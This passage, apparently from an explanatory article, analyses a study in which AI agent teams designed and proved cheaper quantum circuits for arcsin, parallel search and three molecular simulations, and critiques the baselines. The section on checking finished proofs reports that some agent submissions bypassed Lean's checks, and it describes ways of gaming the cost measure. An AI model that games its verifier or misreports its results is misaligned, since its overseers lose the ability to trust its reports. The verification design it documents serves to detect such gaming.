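| Compute the AND of x and y in p | 4 |
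| Compute the AND of p and w in q | 4 |
| CNOT from q to t | 0 |
| Erase q by H and measurement, with a CZ on p and w if the outcome is 1 | 0 |
| Erase p by H and measurement, with a CZ on x and y if the outcome is 1 | 0 |

The circuit has six wires and eight T gates, so its spacetime cost is 6 × 8 = 48. A designer could eliminate wire q by applying the textbook Toffoli gate, which uses seven T gates, directly to p, w and t. That circuit would have five wires and 11 T gates, for a cost of 55, so the six-wire version is better by this measure.

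The rule about outcomes makes no difference here, because a CZ uses no T gates. It would matter if the designer erased p early to reuse its qubit while q was still needed. The value of p would then be gone by the time the circuit erased q. If the measurement of q gave 1, the circuit would have to compute the AND of x and y again to correct the sign, using another four T gates. Half of the runs would take 8 T gates and half would take 12. The library counts 12, while the contest described in *ECDSA.Fail* uses the average, which would be 10 T gates, or 2.5 Toffoli gates in the contest's units.

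Counting the worst case is cautious and, if anything, makes the agents' circuits look slightly worse. It would not work for a program that repeats a step until it succeeds, because in the worst case the program repeats forever. For such programs, the library has a second method that calculates an expected cost by weighting each branch by its probability. The parallel search results use this method.

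### The check on finished proofs

An agent that is rewarded for a low number may find ways to get one without a better circuit. It could weaken the theorem, change a definition so that some T gates no longer count, switch off Lean's checks on its own machine, or simply report a wrong figure. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore did not rely on checks in the agents' own workspace. A separate program, the Lean Comparator, rebuilt each submission in a clean environment and compared it with a frozen copy of the specification. A submission passed only if it met three conditions:

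1. Both theorems, and every definition they depend on directly or indirectly, were identical to those in the frozen copy.
2. The proofs had no gaps left and used no axioms except Lean's three standard ones.
3. The theorem about cost led to the exact figure that the agents reported.

Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an agent that could add its own could prove anything, including that its circuit was correct. The three standard axioms are general principles of mathematics that have nothing to do with quantum circuits. Propositional extensionality treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness lets a mathematician treat equivalent objects as one, and the axiom of choice lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection.

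The proven costs are exact whole numbers, such as 229,357,900,876,653,900 for all 500 fusion runs together. A solution had to pass the same check before a team could add it to the shared wiki, so other teams could build on it without reading the code. Shirobokov and colleagues report that the checks caught bad submissions, including some that had bypassed Lean on the agents' side.

A gate count can be proven for a circuit that nobody has written out in full. The photochemistry circuit has 3.3 million rotation angles, which nobody has calculated yet. The agents proved that suitable angles and gate sequences exist and how many T gates they take, but the proof does not list them.

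The Lean theorems do not cover the baselines, so the reduction factors depend partly on calculations that people have to check.

### When the specification is wrong

Lean can confirm that a circuit meets its specification, but not that the specification asks for the right thing. The P450 circuit without gates, which Shirobokov and colleagues give as an example, would have passed a specification that asked only for the lowest energy. The last step of the algorithm is to measure a register of b qubits, which gives a whole number y, and to convert it into an energy:

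energy = C + s · |cos(πy/2ᵇ)|

The designer chooses the constants C and s along with the circuit. An agent could have set C to the known lowest energy and s to zero. The formula would then give the right answer for any y, and the proof of correctness would be valid.

This case is hypothetical, and no agent did it. The actual specification rules it out, because the same circuit and constants have to work for every level up to 0.1 Ha above the lowest. A circuit that ignores its input gives the same estimate for all of them. That estimate would have to be within 0.001 Ha of the lowest level and no more than 0.001 Ha below the top of the range. Both are possible only if the range is at most 0.002 Ha wide, but it is 0.1 Ha wide.

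Another flaw came up during the search. The way a specification counted Toffoli gates let some candidates get a lower cost without improving the circuit. Researchers and agent teams revised the specification to fix this. Shirobokov and colleagues do not say which problem it affected or how the miscount worked.

The small circuit above shows how such a flaw could arise. If a specification counted every Toffoli gate as four T gates, the five-qubit version would have a cost of 5 × 8 = 40 and would beat the six-qubit version. But a Toffoli gate that acts directly on t needs an extra ancilla to use only four T gates, so no real circuit would achieve that figure. The specifications for the three simulations avoid this kind of error because the agents had to break every Toffoli gate down into Clifford and T gates and prove the circuit correct at that level.

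Both of these flaws would have made the cost too low. A specification can also make it too high if it is stricter than the science requires. The photochemistry circuit has to be correct for every state its qubits can hold, including states that break the rule for exchanging electrons and so never occur in nature. The team chose this requirement to match the older circuit and make the comparison fair, but it prevented the agents from using the exchange rule to save gates, which they could do in the fusion problem.

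## Arcsin and parallel search: two results measured in different units

Unlike the three simulations, arcsin and parallel search are general tools that many quantum algorithms can use. The product of qubits and T gates is 290 times lower for the agents' arcsin circuit than for the published one, and the agents' search procedures need up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries. These factors measure different things, and a change that improves a search by one measure can make it much worse by the other.

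### The arcsin task

Many quantum algorithms, including those for loading data and solving systems of linear equations, have to turn a number y, stored as bits in a register, into an amplitude. A rotation by arcsin(y), the angle whose sine is y, can put a fresh qubit into the state √(1 − y²)|0⟩ + y|1⟩. The register usually holds many values of y in superposition, so the circuit has to calculate arcsin for all of them at once.

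In DeepMind's version of the task, each number has 25 bits: one for the sign, one before the binary point and 23 after it. Neighbouring numbers differ by 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. The error must be no more than 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more than that difference, for all 16,777,217 inputs from −1 to 1.

Arcsin is hardest to approximate near 1 and −1, where its slope grows without limit. When y takes its last step up to 1, arcsin(y) rises by about 4,096 steps. A single polynomial needs a very high degree to follow such a curve closely.

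### The 2018 baseline

The earlier circuit comes from Häner, Roetteler and Svore (2018), in *Optimizing Quantum Circuits for Arithmetic*, who adapted the method of a classical mathematics library called Cephes. For y between 0 and 0.5 they use a polynomial. For larger y they use the identity

arcsin(y) = π/2 − 2 · arcsin(√((1 − y)/2))

which replaces a number near 1 with a small one. If y is 0.92, the square root is 0.2, arcsin(0.2) is about 0.2014, and the result is 1.5708 − 0.4027 = 1.1681. The same polynomial then works for both halves of the range, but the circuit needs a square root. It has to calculate this root even for small y, because the register may hold small and large values in superposition.

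To find √z, the circuit finds 1/√z by Newton's method and then multiplies by z. Newton's method repeatedly replaces a guess x with x(1.5 − zx²/2). For z = 0.04, where the true value of 1/√z is 5, a guess of 4 becomes 4.72, then 4.977, then 4.9998. Each round takes five multiplications, two of them only to clear intermediate results. The circuit can't overwrite the old guesses, so three rounds with 35-bit numbers take seven registers, or 245 qubits.

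Shirobokov and colleagues calculate the baseline from these parts:

| Part of the 2018 circuit | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|
| 1/√z by three Newton rounds, calculated and undone | 71,348 |
| Multiplication by z, calculated and undone | 4,188 |
| Polynomial of degree 3, calculated and undone | 34,608 |
| Total | 110,144 |

At four T gates per Toffoli gate, the total is 440,576 T gates. Multiplying by 245 qubits gives 1.08 × 10⁸. Shirobokov and colleagues call this a lower bound because it leaves out some registers, as well as the steps that choose between the two halves of the range and combine their results.

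The figure for the polynomial seems to come from the wrong row of a table. It is twice 17,304, which Häner and colleagues list for exp(−x). Their entry for arcsin, at the same accuracy and degree, is 7,784. Using the arcsin entry lowers the total from 110,144 to 91,104 Toffoli gates and the agents' reduction to about 241-fold. Their formula for the complete arcsin circuit, including the steps that DeepMind left out, gives 91,240, so 110,144 is not a lower bound on the gate count.

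The qubit count, by contrast, is too low. While the circuit calculates the square root, it also has to store y and the polynomial's result, which takes at least two more 35-bit registers. With 315 qubits and 91,240 Toffoli gates, the cost would be 1.15 × 10⁸ and the reduction about 311-fold. The two errors roughly cancel, so 290-fold is still a fair figure for the 2018 circuit.

### A table instead of a square root

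The agents' circuit has no square root. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 440 intervals and uses a different quadratic on each:

1. Because arcsin(−y) = −arcsin(y), the circuit works with |y| and adjusts the sign of the result. It also splits off |y| itself, so that only the difference between arcsin(|y|) and |y| needs approximating.
2. It finds the interval that contains |y| and stores the interval's number, s, in 9 bits. It also works out t, the position of |y| within the interval.
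3. A lookup produces the three coefficients A, B and C for interval s.
4. The circuit adds A + Bt + Ct² to the output register.
5. It erases the coefficients by measurement and undoes the earlier steps, which returns every ancilla to 0.

The intervals narrow towards 1, each with a width roughly proportional to its distance u from 1. Near 1, arcsin(|y|) is close to π/2 − √(2u), and the error of the best quadratic on an interval scales as the cube of the width times u^(−5/2). Since the width is roughly proportional to u, the error scales as u³ · u^(−5/2) = √u, so the fit improves near 1, where a single polynomial fails.

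This spacing also makes the right interval easy to find. If 1 − |y| starts with three zeros after the binary point, it lies between 1/16 and 1/8, and the next few bits identify the interval within that range. The circuit counts the leading zeros and shifts the remaining bits into a fixed position. The 2018 method compares y with the boundary of every interval in turn. Häner and colleagues' formulas give about 93,000 Toffoli gates for selecting among 440 intervals and loading the coefficients of a quadratic with 25-bit numbers. That would have ruled out a table of this size. The agents' final circuit does the lookup and the addition in 894 T gates.

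Of the circuit's 100 qubits, 50 hold the input and output, leaving 50 ancillas for everything else. The circuit also reuses ancillas. It first adds the 19 high bits of A to the output and erases them, then calculates the remaining coefficient bits on the same qubits.

### How much of the reduction needed Lean

The reduction came in stages, and only the last one used gates that ruled out fast testing:

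| Circuit | Qubits | T gates | Cost | Reduction from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result of the kickmix search, according to the appendix | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 | 217× |
| Best circuit that kickmix can express | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 | 260× |
| Final circuit | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 | 292× |

The paper gives two accounts of how the circuit in the middle row was found. According to the main text, it came from the kickmix search, in which an ordinary computer tests each candidate within seconds. According to the appendix, that search produced only the circuit in the row above, and the agents then moved to Lean, the proof checker, where they cut the cost from 498,168 to 415,200 with gates that kickmix also allows. The work in Lean lowered the cost by 11% on the first account and by 26% on the second. On both accounts, fast testing had already reduced it more than 200-fold.

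The last 11% comes from the lookup. Each bit of a coefficient depends only on the interval number s, so a circuit can compute it as an XOR of products of bits of s, such as s₁s₄ ⊕ s₂s₃s₇ ⊕ s₅. The XORs are CNOTs, which this measure doesn't count, but each product of two bits needs an AND, which uses four T gates. The kickmix version calculates the products one by one.

The final circuit replaces most of these products with 41 blocks that use interference. Each block puts the coefficient's qubit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, then uses T gates and their inverses to change the sign of the 1 part if the coefficient bit should be 1. An H gate then turns the qubit into 1 if the sign changed and 0 if it didn't. A block that combines r products takes 2r + 2 T gates instead of 4r, so two products take 6 instead of 8, and seven take 16 instead of 28. The block also leaves a sign that depends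 on s, which Clifford gates can remove.

Together, the blocks use 594 T gates to replace 262 ANDs that would have taken 1,048. The remaining 776 ANDs take 3,104 T gates, for a total of 3,698. Kickmix can't express the blocks because they put a definite bit into a superposition.

### Is 2018 a fair starting point?

The comparison favors the baseline on accuracy because its error is about 10⁻⁶, eight times the limit for the agents' circuit. Häner and colleagues also tested more accurate settings, including one with four Newton rounds and 50-bit numbers. If the polynomial stays at degree 3, their formula gives about 220,000 Toffoli gates on 400 qubits for that setting, more than three times the baseline's cost. A circuit tuned to an error of exactly 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ would probably have a cost between those two.

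But the baseline is also eight years old, and its square-root count was presented only as an upper bound, because the early Newton rounds don't need all 35 bits. Its adders are dated too. Adding two n-bit numbers takes 2n − 1 Toffoli gates with the baseline's adder and about n with Gidney's later one. For a controlled addition, which happens only if another qubit is 1, the count falls from 3n + 3 to about 2n. Multiplication consists mostly of controlled additions, so newer adders alone would save roughly a third of the gates. *Optimised T counts and active volume estimates* (2025) starts its update of Häner's polynomial circuit by replacing these adders.

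The square root has improved even more. In a footnote, Shirobokov and colleagues mention a circuit by Khattar and colleagues that calculates 1/√x to a relative error of 2⁻²⁴, using 7,735 Toffoli gates and 260 qubits. They estimate that it could lower the baseline by up to a factor of three, which would leave about a 100-fold reduction. The circuit appeared in late October 2026, less than a month before the DeepMind preprint. The team didn't update this baseline, though it did update the photochemistry and P450 baselines with other results from 2026.

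Few complete arcsin circuits seem to have appeared since 2018. Burge, Barbeau and Garcia-Alfaro published one in 2024 based on CORDIC, which approximates an angle through repeated shifts and additions. When the DeepMind team ran the 2024 code on this task, the largest error was 9 × 10⁻³, or 72,000 times the limit. AI agents had also designed a circuit for the related function arcsin(c/X), but only for a restricted range of inputs.

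Some programs could avoid the square root by scaling their numbers down until they all lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where the polynomial is enough, as Häner and colleagues point out. According to their arcsin entry, this takes 62,272 T gates on 134 qubits for an error of 10⁻⁷. The agents' circuit is only about 23 times better than this. The drawback of scaling is that halving an amplitude cuts the probability of the wanted outcome to a quarter, so the program has to run more often or amplify the result.

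About 100-fold is therefore a better estimate of the improvement over what people could have assembled from published parts in late 2026. Newer adders would lower that figure further, but it would still be much larger than the reduction for any of the three simulations.

### What an oracle round counts

In the search problem, k of the N items in a list are marked, and the program is given k but not which items are marked. In each round, it can use an oracle, which recognises marked items, on up to m items or superpositions of items at once. The program must always end with a correct answer, and its score is the expected number of rounds.

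DeepMind set two versions of the task, finding any one marked item and finding all of them. The agents' circuits cover 121 combinations of m and k, where m and k are each a power of two up to 1,024. The Lean theorems hold for all sufficiently long lists, so they describe the limit of large N rather than any particular list length.

With one query at a time, the standard method is Grover's algorithm. It starts with an equal superposition of all items, in which the marked items have a total probability of k/N. An arrow can represent this state, at an angle φ from the direction "unmarked", and a measurement finds a marked item with probability sin²φ. At the start, φ is about √(k/N). Each query, followed by a fixed operation called the diffusion step, turns the arrow by twice this starting angle. The arrow reaches 90 degrees, or π/2, after about (π/4)√(N/k) queries. For one marked item in a million,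 this takes about 785 queries, while an ordinary search would check half a million items on average.

No algorithm can improve on √N scaling, so researchers compete to lower the constant in front of √N. DeepMind expresses these constants as fractions of Grover's π/4.

### Stopping early: 0.879

The last queries of Grover's algorithm do little, because sin²φ hardly changes near π/2. In 1998, Michel Boyer and colleagues showed that it is better to stop earlier, measure, and start again after a failure. A run that stops at angle φ takes (φ/2)√(N/k) queries and succeeds with probability sin²φ, so the expected total is

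(φ / (2 sin²φ)) · √(N/k)

The expected total number of queries is smallest when tan φ = 2φ, or φ is about 1.166 radians (67 degrees). Each run then succeeds with a probability of 84.5%, and the expected total is 2φ/(π sin²φ) = 0.879 times Grover's (π/4)√(N/k). For one item in a million, a run takes 583 queries and the expected total is 690.

### Measuring weakly: 0.818

A failed run still loses all its progress. Fang and Heunen (2026), in *Weakly Measured Loops for Quantum Amplitude Amplification*, avoid this with a weak measurement, which has a small chance of finding the marked item but barely disturbs the state if it fails. At strength κ, it succeeds with probability κ sin²φ. A failure slightly shrinks the marked part of the state, which turns the arrow back a little.

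Their method first rotates the state to 45 degrees, or π/4, which takes half as many queries as Grover's full rotation. It then alternates weak measurements with single rotations, and chooses κ so that each failure turns the arrow back by exactly as much as the next rotation turns it forward. The constant follows in four steps, with θ for √(k/N):

1. One query turns the arrow forward by 2θ. Near π/4, a failed measurement turns it back by about κ/4, so κ has to be 8θ.
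2. At π/4, sin²φ is 1/2, so each measurement succeeds with probability κ/2 = 4θ.
3. The expected number of measurements is therefore 1/(4θ), or (1/4)√(N/k). Each takes one query, because the same use of the oracle serves the measurement and the following rotation.
4. Adding the (π/8)√(N/k) queries of the first part and dividing by Grover's total gives 1/2 + 1/π, or 0.818.

The expected total for one item in a million is 643 queries. For this kind of loop, the same calculation with an angle φ gives an expected total of (φ/2 + 1/(4 tan φ))√(N/k) queries, which is smallest at the chosen angle, π/4.

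All of this assumes that the searcher knows k, which is the only case DeepMind's results cover. If k is unknown, Fang and Heunen's method needs about 1.01√(N/k) rotations instead of 0.64√(N/k).

### Finding any one item with parallel queries

Zalka (1999), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, proved that querying m oracles in parallel can reduce the number of rounds by a factor of at most about √m, even if a single quantum computer uses them all together. For one marked item, dividing the list into m blocks and searching them simultaneously already achieves this. The weakly measured loop works within each block, so 0.818 was already achievable in this case, and the agents only matched it.

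Dividing the list works badly if there are several marked items, because the right number of rotations depends on how many are in each block, which is unknown. *Generalized Quantum Search with Parallelism* (Gingrich, Williams and Cerf, 2000) instead uses m independent searches of the whole list, run side by side until one succeeds. By DeepMind's measure, this takes between 0.942 (for m = 2) and 0.997 (for m = 1,024) times the reference value, which for k marked items is (π/4)√(N/(mk)).

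The agents' circuit makes the m queries act as a single query that searches for groups of m items containing an odd number of marked ones. In a long list, a random group has a probability of about mk/N of containing a marked item and almost never contains two. The calculation for a single query then applies with mk/N in place of k/N, which gives 0.818 for every m and k. Dividing 0.997 by 0.818 gives the largest gain for this task, 1.22-fold.

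### Finding all the items

To find all the marked items, a program can search for them one after another and ignore those it has already found. The strongest published method for parallel queries and several marked items comes from *Quantum search for multiple items using parallel queries* (Grover and Radhakrishnan, 2004). It divides the list into m blocks at random. In each block, it searches as if there were t marked items, then t − 1, and so on down to one. When the assumed number reaches the true number, the search is certain to find an item. From then on, both numbers fall by one with each search, so by the end it has found every marked item in the block.

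Uneven blocks make this method slow. If 1,024 marked items fall at random into 1,024 blocks, about 37% of the blocks get none, and a few get five or more. The empty blocks use up queries while the program works through the others.

The agents' best method for k ≤ m does not divide the list at all:

1. The circuit prepares an equal superposition of all possible sets of m items.
2. One round queries all m items in each set. The sign of a set changes if it contains an odd number of marked items that the program has not yet found.
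3. A fixed operation then moves amplitude between sets. Mathematicians call the underlying network a Johnson graph, in which two sets are neighbours if they differ in one item.
4. After fewer than √(N/m) repetitions of steps 2 and 3, most of the amplitude is on sets that contain all the remaining marked items. A final query records those items, and a measurement shows how many there are.
5. If any are missing, the program searches for them again.

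The signs alone would not be enough. A list of five items, two of them marked, has ten possible sets of two. The six sets with exactly one marked item get a minus sign, but the set with both marked items keeps its plus sign, as do the three sets with neither. The movement between sets has to separate these cases by carrying amplitude from sets with no marked items, through sets with some, to sets with all of them.

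The agents' circuits for finding all items improve on the baseline by up to 2.57-fold whenever there are at least two items to find. Some of the gain comes from combining older ideas. With one query at a time, for example, the baseline uses the early-stopping method for each item, at 0.879. Replacing that method with weak measurements, at 0.818, gives a gain of about 7%. In another of the agents' combinations, every register runs its own weakly measured search of the whole list. When one register finds an item, it starts again while the others keep their progress.

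The baseline for several queries is also partly DeepMind's own work. The 2004 paper gives only the order of magnitude for finding the items that the first pass misses, so Shirobokov and colleagues designed a second pass and chose the best starting value of t for the first. A more careful version of the old method, with weak measurements, might need fewer rounds, which would reduce the 2.57.

### When work between queries can count as free

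Operations between rounds aren't counted, whatever they do and however many qubits they act on, as long as they don't depend on which items are marked. This convention is common in the theory of search, and it often makes little difference for Grover's algorithm. For a list of about a billion items, the diffusion step acts on 30 qubits and takes 28 ANDs, or 112 T gates. An oracle that runs an encryption routine or checks a long list of conditions might take a million T gates, and the diffusion step would add about 0.01% to that.

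The convention is harder to accept for the method that uses sets. Its fixed operation acts on all m items together, and storing m = 1,024 items out of a billion takes 30,720 qubits. If the oracle is simple, the work between rounds could take more gates than the queries and cancel a gain of 2.57. This objection is weaker for the combinations of older methods, in which each register mostly runs its own search.

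Other researchers have counted more than queries. *Depth optimization of quantum search algorithms beyond Grover's algorithm* (2019) looks for the shortest circuit, including the steps between queries, and also considers running parts of a search on several quantum computers. The method of Gingrich and colleagues could also run on separate machines, but the agents' new methods need one machine that can entangle all m registers.

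Counting rounds makes sense for someone who has plenty of hardware and wants an answer quickly, but it would mislead someone who wants to save resources. With one marked item in a million and m = 100, the weakly measured search takes about 64 rounds instead of 643. But each round uses the oracle 100 times, so the total number of queries rises from 643 to about 6,400. The search also needs roughly 100 times as many qubits and 10 times as many T gates, and the measure that DeepMind uses for arcsin is about 1,000 times higher.

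## Where the savings in the three simulations come from

The agents' fusion circuit saves mainly by using fewer walk steps, the P450 circuit by using fewer T gates per step and fewer qubits, and the photochemistry circuit by using fewer walk steps and fewer T gates per step.

| Simulation | Walk steps | T gates per step (average) | Logical qubits | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion stopping power | 9.60 million → 747,000 (12.8× fewer) | 99,900 → 141,500 (1.42× more) | 5,650 → 4,338 (1.30× fewer) | 11.8× |
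| Photochemistry | 8.93 million → 3.33 million (2.68× fewer) | 90,000 → 30,200 (2.98× fewer) | 6,198 → 6,033 (1.03× fewer) | 8.22× |
| Cytochrome P450 | 49,060 → 47,487 (1.03× fewer) | 46,100 → 27,600 (1.67× fewer) | 481 → 333 (1.44× fewer) | 2.49× |

### Fusion: from momenta to positions

The older fusion circuit by Rubin and colleagues describes each electron by its momentum. This is convenient for kinetic energy, which depends only on a particle's own momentum, but awkward for electric forces. When two electrons repel each other, one gains the momentum that the other loses. Each of the three components of this transfer can be anything from −62 to 62 units, so there are nearly two million possible transfers. The energy operator has a term for each, and the weights of these terms add up to the 22.53 Ha that each pair of particles contributes to λ.

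If the circuit describes the electrons by their positions instead, the repulsion between two electrons is a single number that depends on the distance between them. The agents' circuit therefore uses a quantum Fourier transform in every walk step to move all 218 electrons onto a grid of positions. It applies the forces on the electrons there and transforms the electrons back to the momentum description. It handles kinetic energy and the force between the alpha particle and the protons in the momentum description.

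According to Shirobokov and colleagues, this change alone halves each pair's contribution to λ, to 11.3 Ha, but the extra gates in each step cancel the gain. The change helps only because using positions lets the circuit exploit the Pauli exclusion principle, which limits how many electrons can be in the same place.

The principle holds because the amplitude changes sign when two electrons of the same spin trade places. If both were on the same grid point, trading places would change nothing, so the amplitude would have to equal its own negative, which means it must be zero. Since an electron's spin is either up or down, a grid point can hold at most two electrons, one of each spin. The qubits can also represent impossible states, such as one with all 218 electrons on one point right next to a proton. The older circuit handles these states correctly too, and its λ is large enough to cover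 them.

The agents' circuit is correct only for possible states. Suppose each electron on a certain grid point near a proton has the energy −v. If there are n electrons on the point, their energy is −vn, which is the same as v(1 − n) − v. The last −v is a constant and doesn't affect how the particles move, so the circuit only has to produce v(1 − n). It uses an ancilla in an equal superposition of two branches. Each electron on the point multiplies the amplitude by i in one branch and by −i in the other, and the circuit then averages the branches. The average is cos(πn/2):

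| Electrons on the point (n) | Average of the two branches | Value needed (1 − n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 |

The average is wrong only when the point holds three or more electrons, which never happens. Its size never exceeds 1, so the point adds only v to λ, rather than v for every electron that the qubits could place there.

The circuit uses T gates to check every electron against each nearby grid point, so the method is worthwhile only at short range, where the forces are strong. The circuit therefore splits the potential at 1.4 Ha. The potential is below this value at distances of more than about 0.6 bohr (0.03 nanometres), where the circuit goes back to treating each pair separately. This long-range part adds only 0.74 Ha per pair, or about 52,000 Ha for all 70,741 electron–proton and electron–electron pairs, compared with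 1.59 million Ha for the same pairs in the older circuit. Adding the short-range part and the remaining terms gives a λ of 1.356 × 10⁵ Ha, about 12.9 times lower than before.

The next largest improvement is in how the circuit handles the protons, which can be anywhere in the box and usually lie between grid points. To calculate a proton's pull, the circuit shifts all the electrons so that the proton lands on a grid point, then shifts them back. In the momentum description, shifting all the electrons by the same distance only multiplies each amplitude by a phase that depends on the distance and the electrons' total momentum.

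Earlier versions of the agents' circuit calculated the electrons' total momentum before each shift and cleared it afterwards. They added up 218 momenta four times per step, which took about a fifth of the T gates. The final version keeps the total in a register between walk steps. The electrons' repulsion of each other doesn't change the total, so only the protons and the alpha particle can change it. These act on the electrons in the position part of the step, so the circuit clears the register before that part and recalculates the total afterwards. This takes two sums per step instead of four and saves 10% of the T gates.

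Each of the total's three components is a sum of 218 numbers between −31 and 31 and needs 14 bits, including the sign, so the register has 42 qubits. It makes up only about 1% of the circuit's qubits and reduces the number of T gates by 10%.

The circuit's 390 ancillas include the 42 qubits for the total momentum, 48 for the phase gradient register and 87 that mainly select the terms of the energy operator. The remaining 213 are workspace that every subroutine uses and then returns to 0. Several teams of agents worked on this workspace, cutting one register from 288 to 231 qubits over five successive wiki entries and to 210 in later ones.

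### Photochemistry: three cheaper routines

The photochemistry molecule resembles compounds that chemists have proposed for solar energy devices. After it absorbs light, its protons move along with its electrons and can tunnel through barriers that would stop a classical particle. Kassal (2008), in *Polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the simulation of chemical dynamics*, argued that quantum computers should simulate nuclei and electrons together rather than separate their motions. This is both more efficient and more accurate for reactions with more than about four atoms.

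The older circuit comes from *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (Pocrnic, Loaiza and colleagues, 2026). It uses nearly all of its T gates for three tasks, and the agents found a routine for each that uses fewer.

| Task in each walk step | T gates in the older circuit | T gates in the agents' circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the coordinates of the selected pair of particles | 46,800 | 25,102 |
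| Preparing the weights of the terms | 22,500 | 1,256 |
| Evaluating 1/r, where r is the distance between the two particles | 19,800 | 3,060 |
| Everything else | about 900 | 698 |
| Total | about 90,000 | 30,116 |

**Fetching the coordinates.** The part of the circuit that calculates the force between two particles always works on the same qubits. The older circuit swaps the selected pair's coordinates with those of the two particles normally stored there, then swaps them back after the calculation. Because the selection is in superposition, the circuit needs controlled swaps for all 234 particles, one for each of a particle's 24 qubits. Swapping back takes as many T gates as swapping in.

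The agents' circuit leaves the particles where they are and copies the selected coordinates into ancillas. If a particle is in a superposition of two positions, the ancillas hold the matching position in each branch and are entangled with the particle. The theorem against copying an unknown quantum state allows this because it rules out only independent duplicates. Because the original coordinates are still in place, the circuit can erase the copy by measurement and correct the signs with CZ gates, as in Gidney's AND. Copying takes 24,194 T gates, while erasing takes only 908.

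One team proposed this idea at a forum session, and another team refined and proved it. It lowered the cost by 34%, the largest single drop in the photochemistry search.

**Evaluating 1/r.** Calculating r² from whole-number coordinates takes only subtractions and squares, but calculating 1/r from r² normally takes a square root and a division. Both circuits avoid those two steps by producing 1/r as an average over many branches of a superposition.

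In the older circuit, an ancilla register holds every number m from 0 to M − 1 in equal superposition. Branches with m below M/r get a plus sign, and the signs of the others alternate, so they cancel. If r is 4, a quarter of the branches remain and the average is about 1/4. The circuit compares m²r² with M² to determine which branches to keep. For this molecule m has 30 bits, so the circuit multiplies a 60-bit number by an 18-bit one, and this multiplication takes more gates than any other part of the routine.

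The agents' circuit divides the range of r² into intervals and approximates 1/r on each by a cubic polynomial. If x is the position within the interval, from 0 to 1, the polynomial is

w₀(1 − x)³ + 3w₁x(1 − x)² + 3w₂x²(1 − x) + w₃x³

If three numbers between 0 and 1 are drawn at random, the factors in front of the four w's are the probabilities that none, one, two or all three of the numbers are smaller than x. The circuit therefore compares x with three registers in equal superposition, counts how many are smaller, and looks up the matching w in a table of 512 numbers. The average of these w's over all branches is the polynomial, so the circuit doesn't need to multiply any powers of x.

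For example, on the interval from r² = 4 to r² = 8, suitable values for the four w's are 0.500, 0.417, 0.383 and 0.354. At r² = 6, x is 1/2 and the four probabilities are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The weighted average is 0.407, and the true value, 1/√6, is 0.408. The actual circuit uses narrower intervals and is more accurate.

A carbon nucleus has six times the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, so its terms need six times the weight. The older circuit prepares these unequal weights with alias sampling, which picks a nucleus at random and sometimes replaces it with another according to a stored table. The circuit runs this preparation three times to remove unwanted parts of the superposition.

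The agents' circuit treats a nucleus of charge 6 as six unit charges at the same point. It prepares an equal superposition of labels and uses a few logic gates to assign six labels to each carbon nucleus, one to each hydrogen, seven to each nitrogen and eight to the oxygen. This gives the exact weights because the charges are all small whole numbers. Other researchers had already proposed this method for nuclei, and the agents extended it to every weight in the energy operator.

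### A probable unit error in the photochemistry baseline

The agents' circuit also takes 2.68 times fewer walk steps than the older one, but most of this saving appears to come from correcting an error. The baseline of 8.93 million steps already includes the tighter formula from *Improved constant factors for qubitized Hamiltonian simulation* (Pocrnic and Motlagh, 2026), so the difference has to come from λ, which is 2.16 × 10⁵ Ha in the published version and 8.045 × 10⁴ Ha in the agents'.

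Pocrnic and colleagues list the width of the simulated box as 44 ångströms, or 83.15 bohr. Their formula for λ requires the width in bohr:

| Width used in the formula | Potential energy part of λ | Kinetic energy part of λ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.15 bohr (44 ångströms) | 89,500 Ha | 13,100 Ha | 1.03 × 10⁵ Ha |
| 44 bohr | 169,100 Ha | 46,900 Ha | 2.16 × 10⁵ Ha |

Only the second row matches the published value. For the other four reactions in the study, too, the formula gives the published λ only if the width in ångströms is entered as if it were in bohr. The number of qubits per coordinate, however, fits the full 44 ångströms. This looks very much like a unit error, which made the box too small and the forces and kinetic energies in it too large.

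Shirobokov and colleagues used the published λ for the baseline but the correct width for the agents' circuit. A factor of about 2.1 in the 2.68-fold reduction in steps therefore seems to come from the correction. The remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from a lower λ at the same width. With the corrected λ, the baseline would need about 4.24 million steps, and the overall reduction would be about 3.9-fold instead of 8.22-fold.

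A second discrepancy has the opposite effect. By Pocrnic and colleagues' own formula, swapping the coordinates in and back takes 23,292 Toffoli gates per step, or about 93,000 T gates. Their total for the whole step is only 90,000 T gates, and it seems to include only half of the swaps. If the formula is right, the older step takes about 136,000 T gates. With both corrections, the agents' reduction would be about 5.9-fold.

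The new routines for fetching coordinates, evaluating 1/r and preparing weights cut the T gates per step by a factor of 3 by the published count, or by about 4.5 if the older step has twice as many swaps.

### P450: one qubit for each choice

The walk step for P450 acts on combinations of the molecule's 58 orbitals. To apply a term of the energy operator, the circuit makes 57 rotations that turn the combination for that term into a single orbital, acts on that orbital, and then reverses the rotations. The rotation angles depend on which term is selected, and the selection is in superposition.

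The baseline stores the selected term as a binary number. It looks up the 13-bit angles in a table, 19 at a time, so the angles fill a 247-qubit register.

The agents' circuit uses a one-hot register instead, in which each possible choice has its own qubit and only the qubit of the selected choice is 1. Here is a small example with four terms and three-bit angles:

| Selected term | One-hot register (h₀ h₁ h₂ h₃) | Angle |
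|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 101 |
| 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 011 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 | 110 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 1 | 001 |

The first bit of the angle is 1 for terms 0 and 2, so it equals h₀ ⊕ h₂. The second is h₁ ⊕ h₂ and the third is h₀ ⊕ h₁ ⊕ h₃. The circuit can calculate all three with CNOTs alone. Building the register takes a single AND, which uses four T gates. This AND of the two binary digits gives h₃, and CNOTs can produce the other three qubits from h₃ and the digits. Once the register is built, the circuit can read any number of angles without a table lookup.

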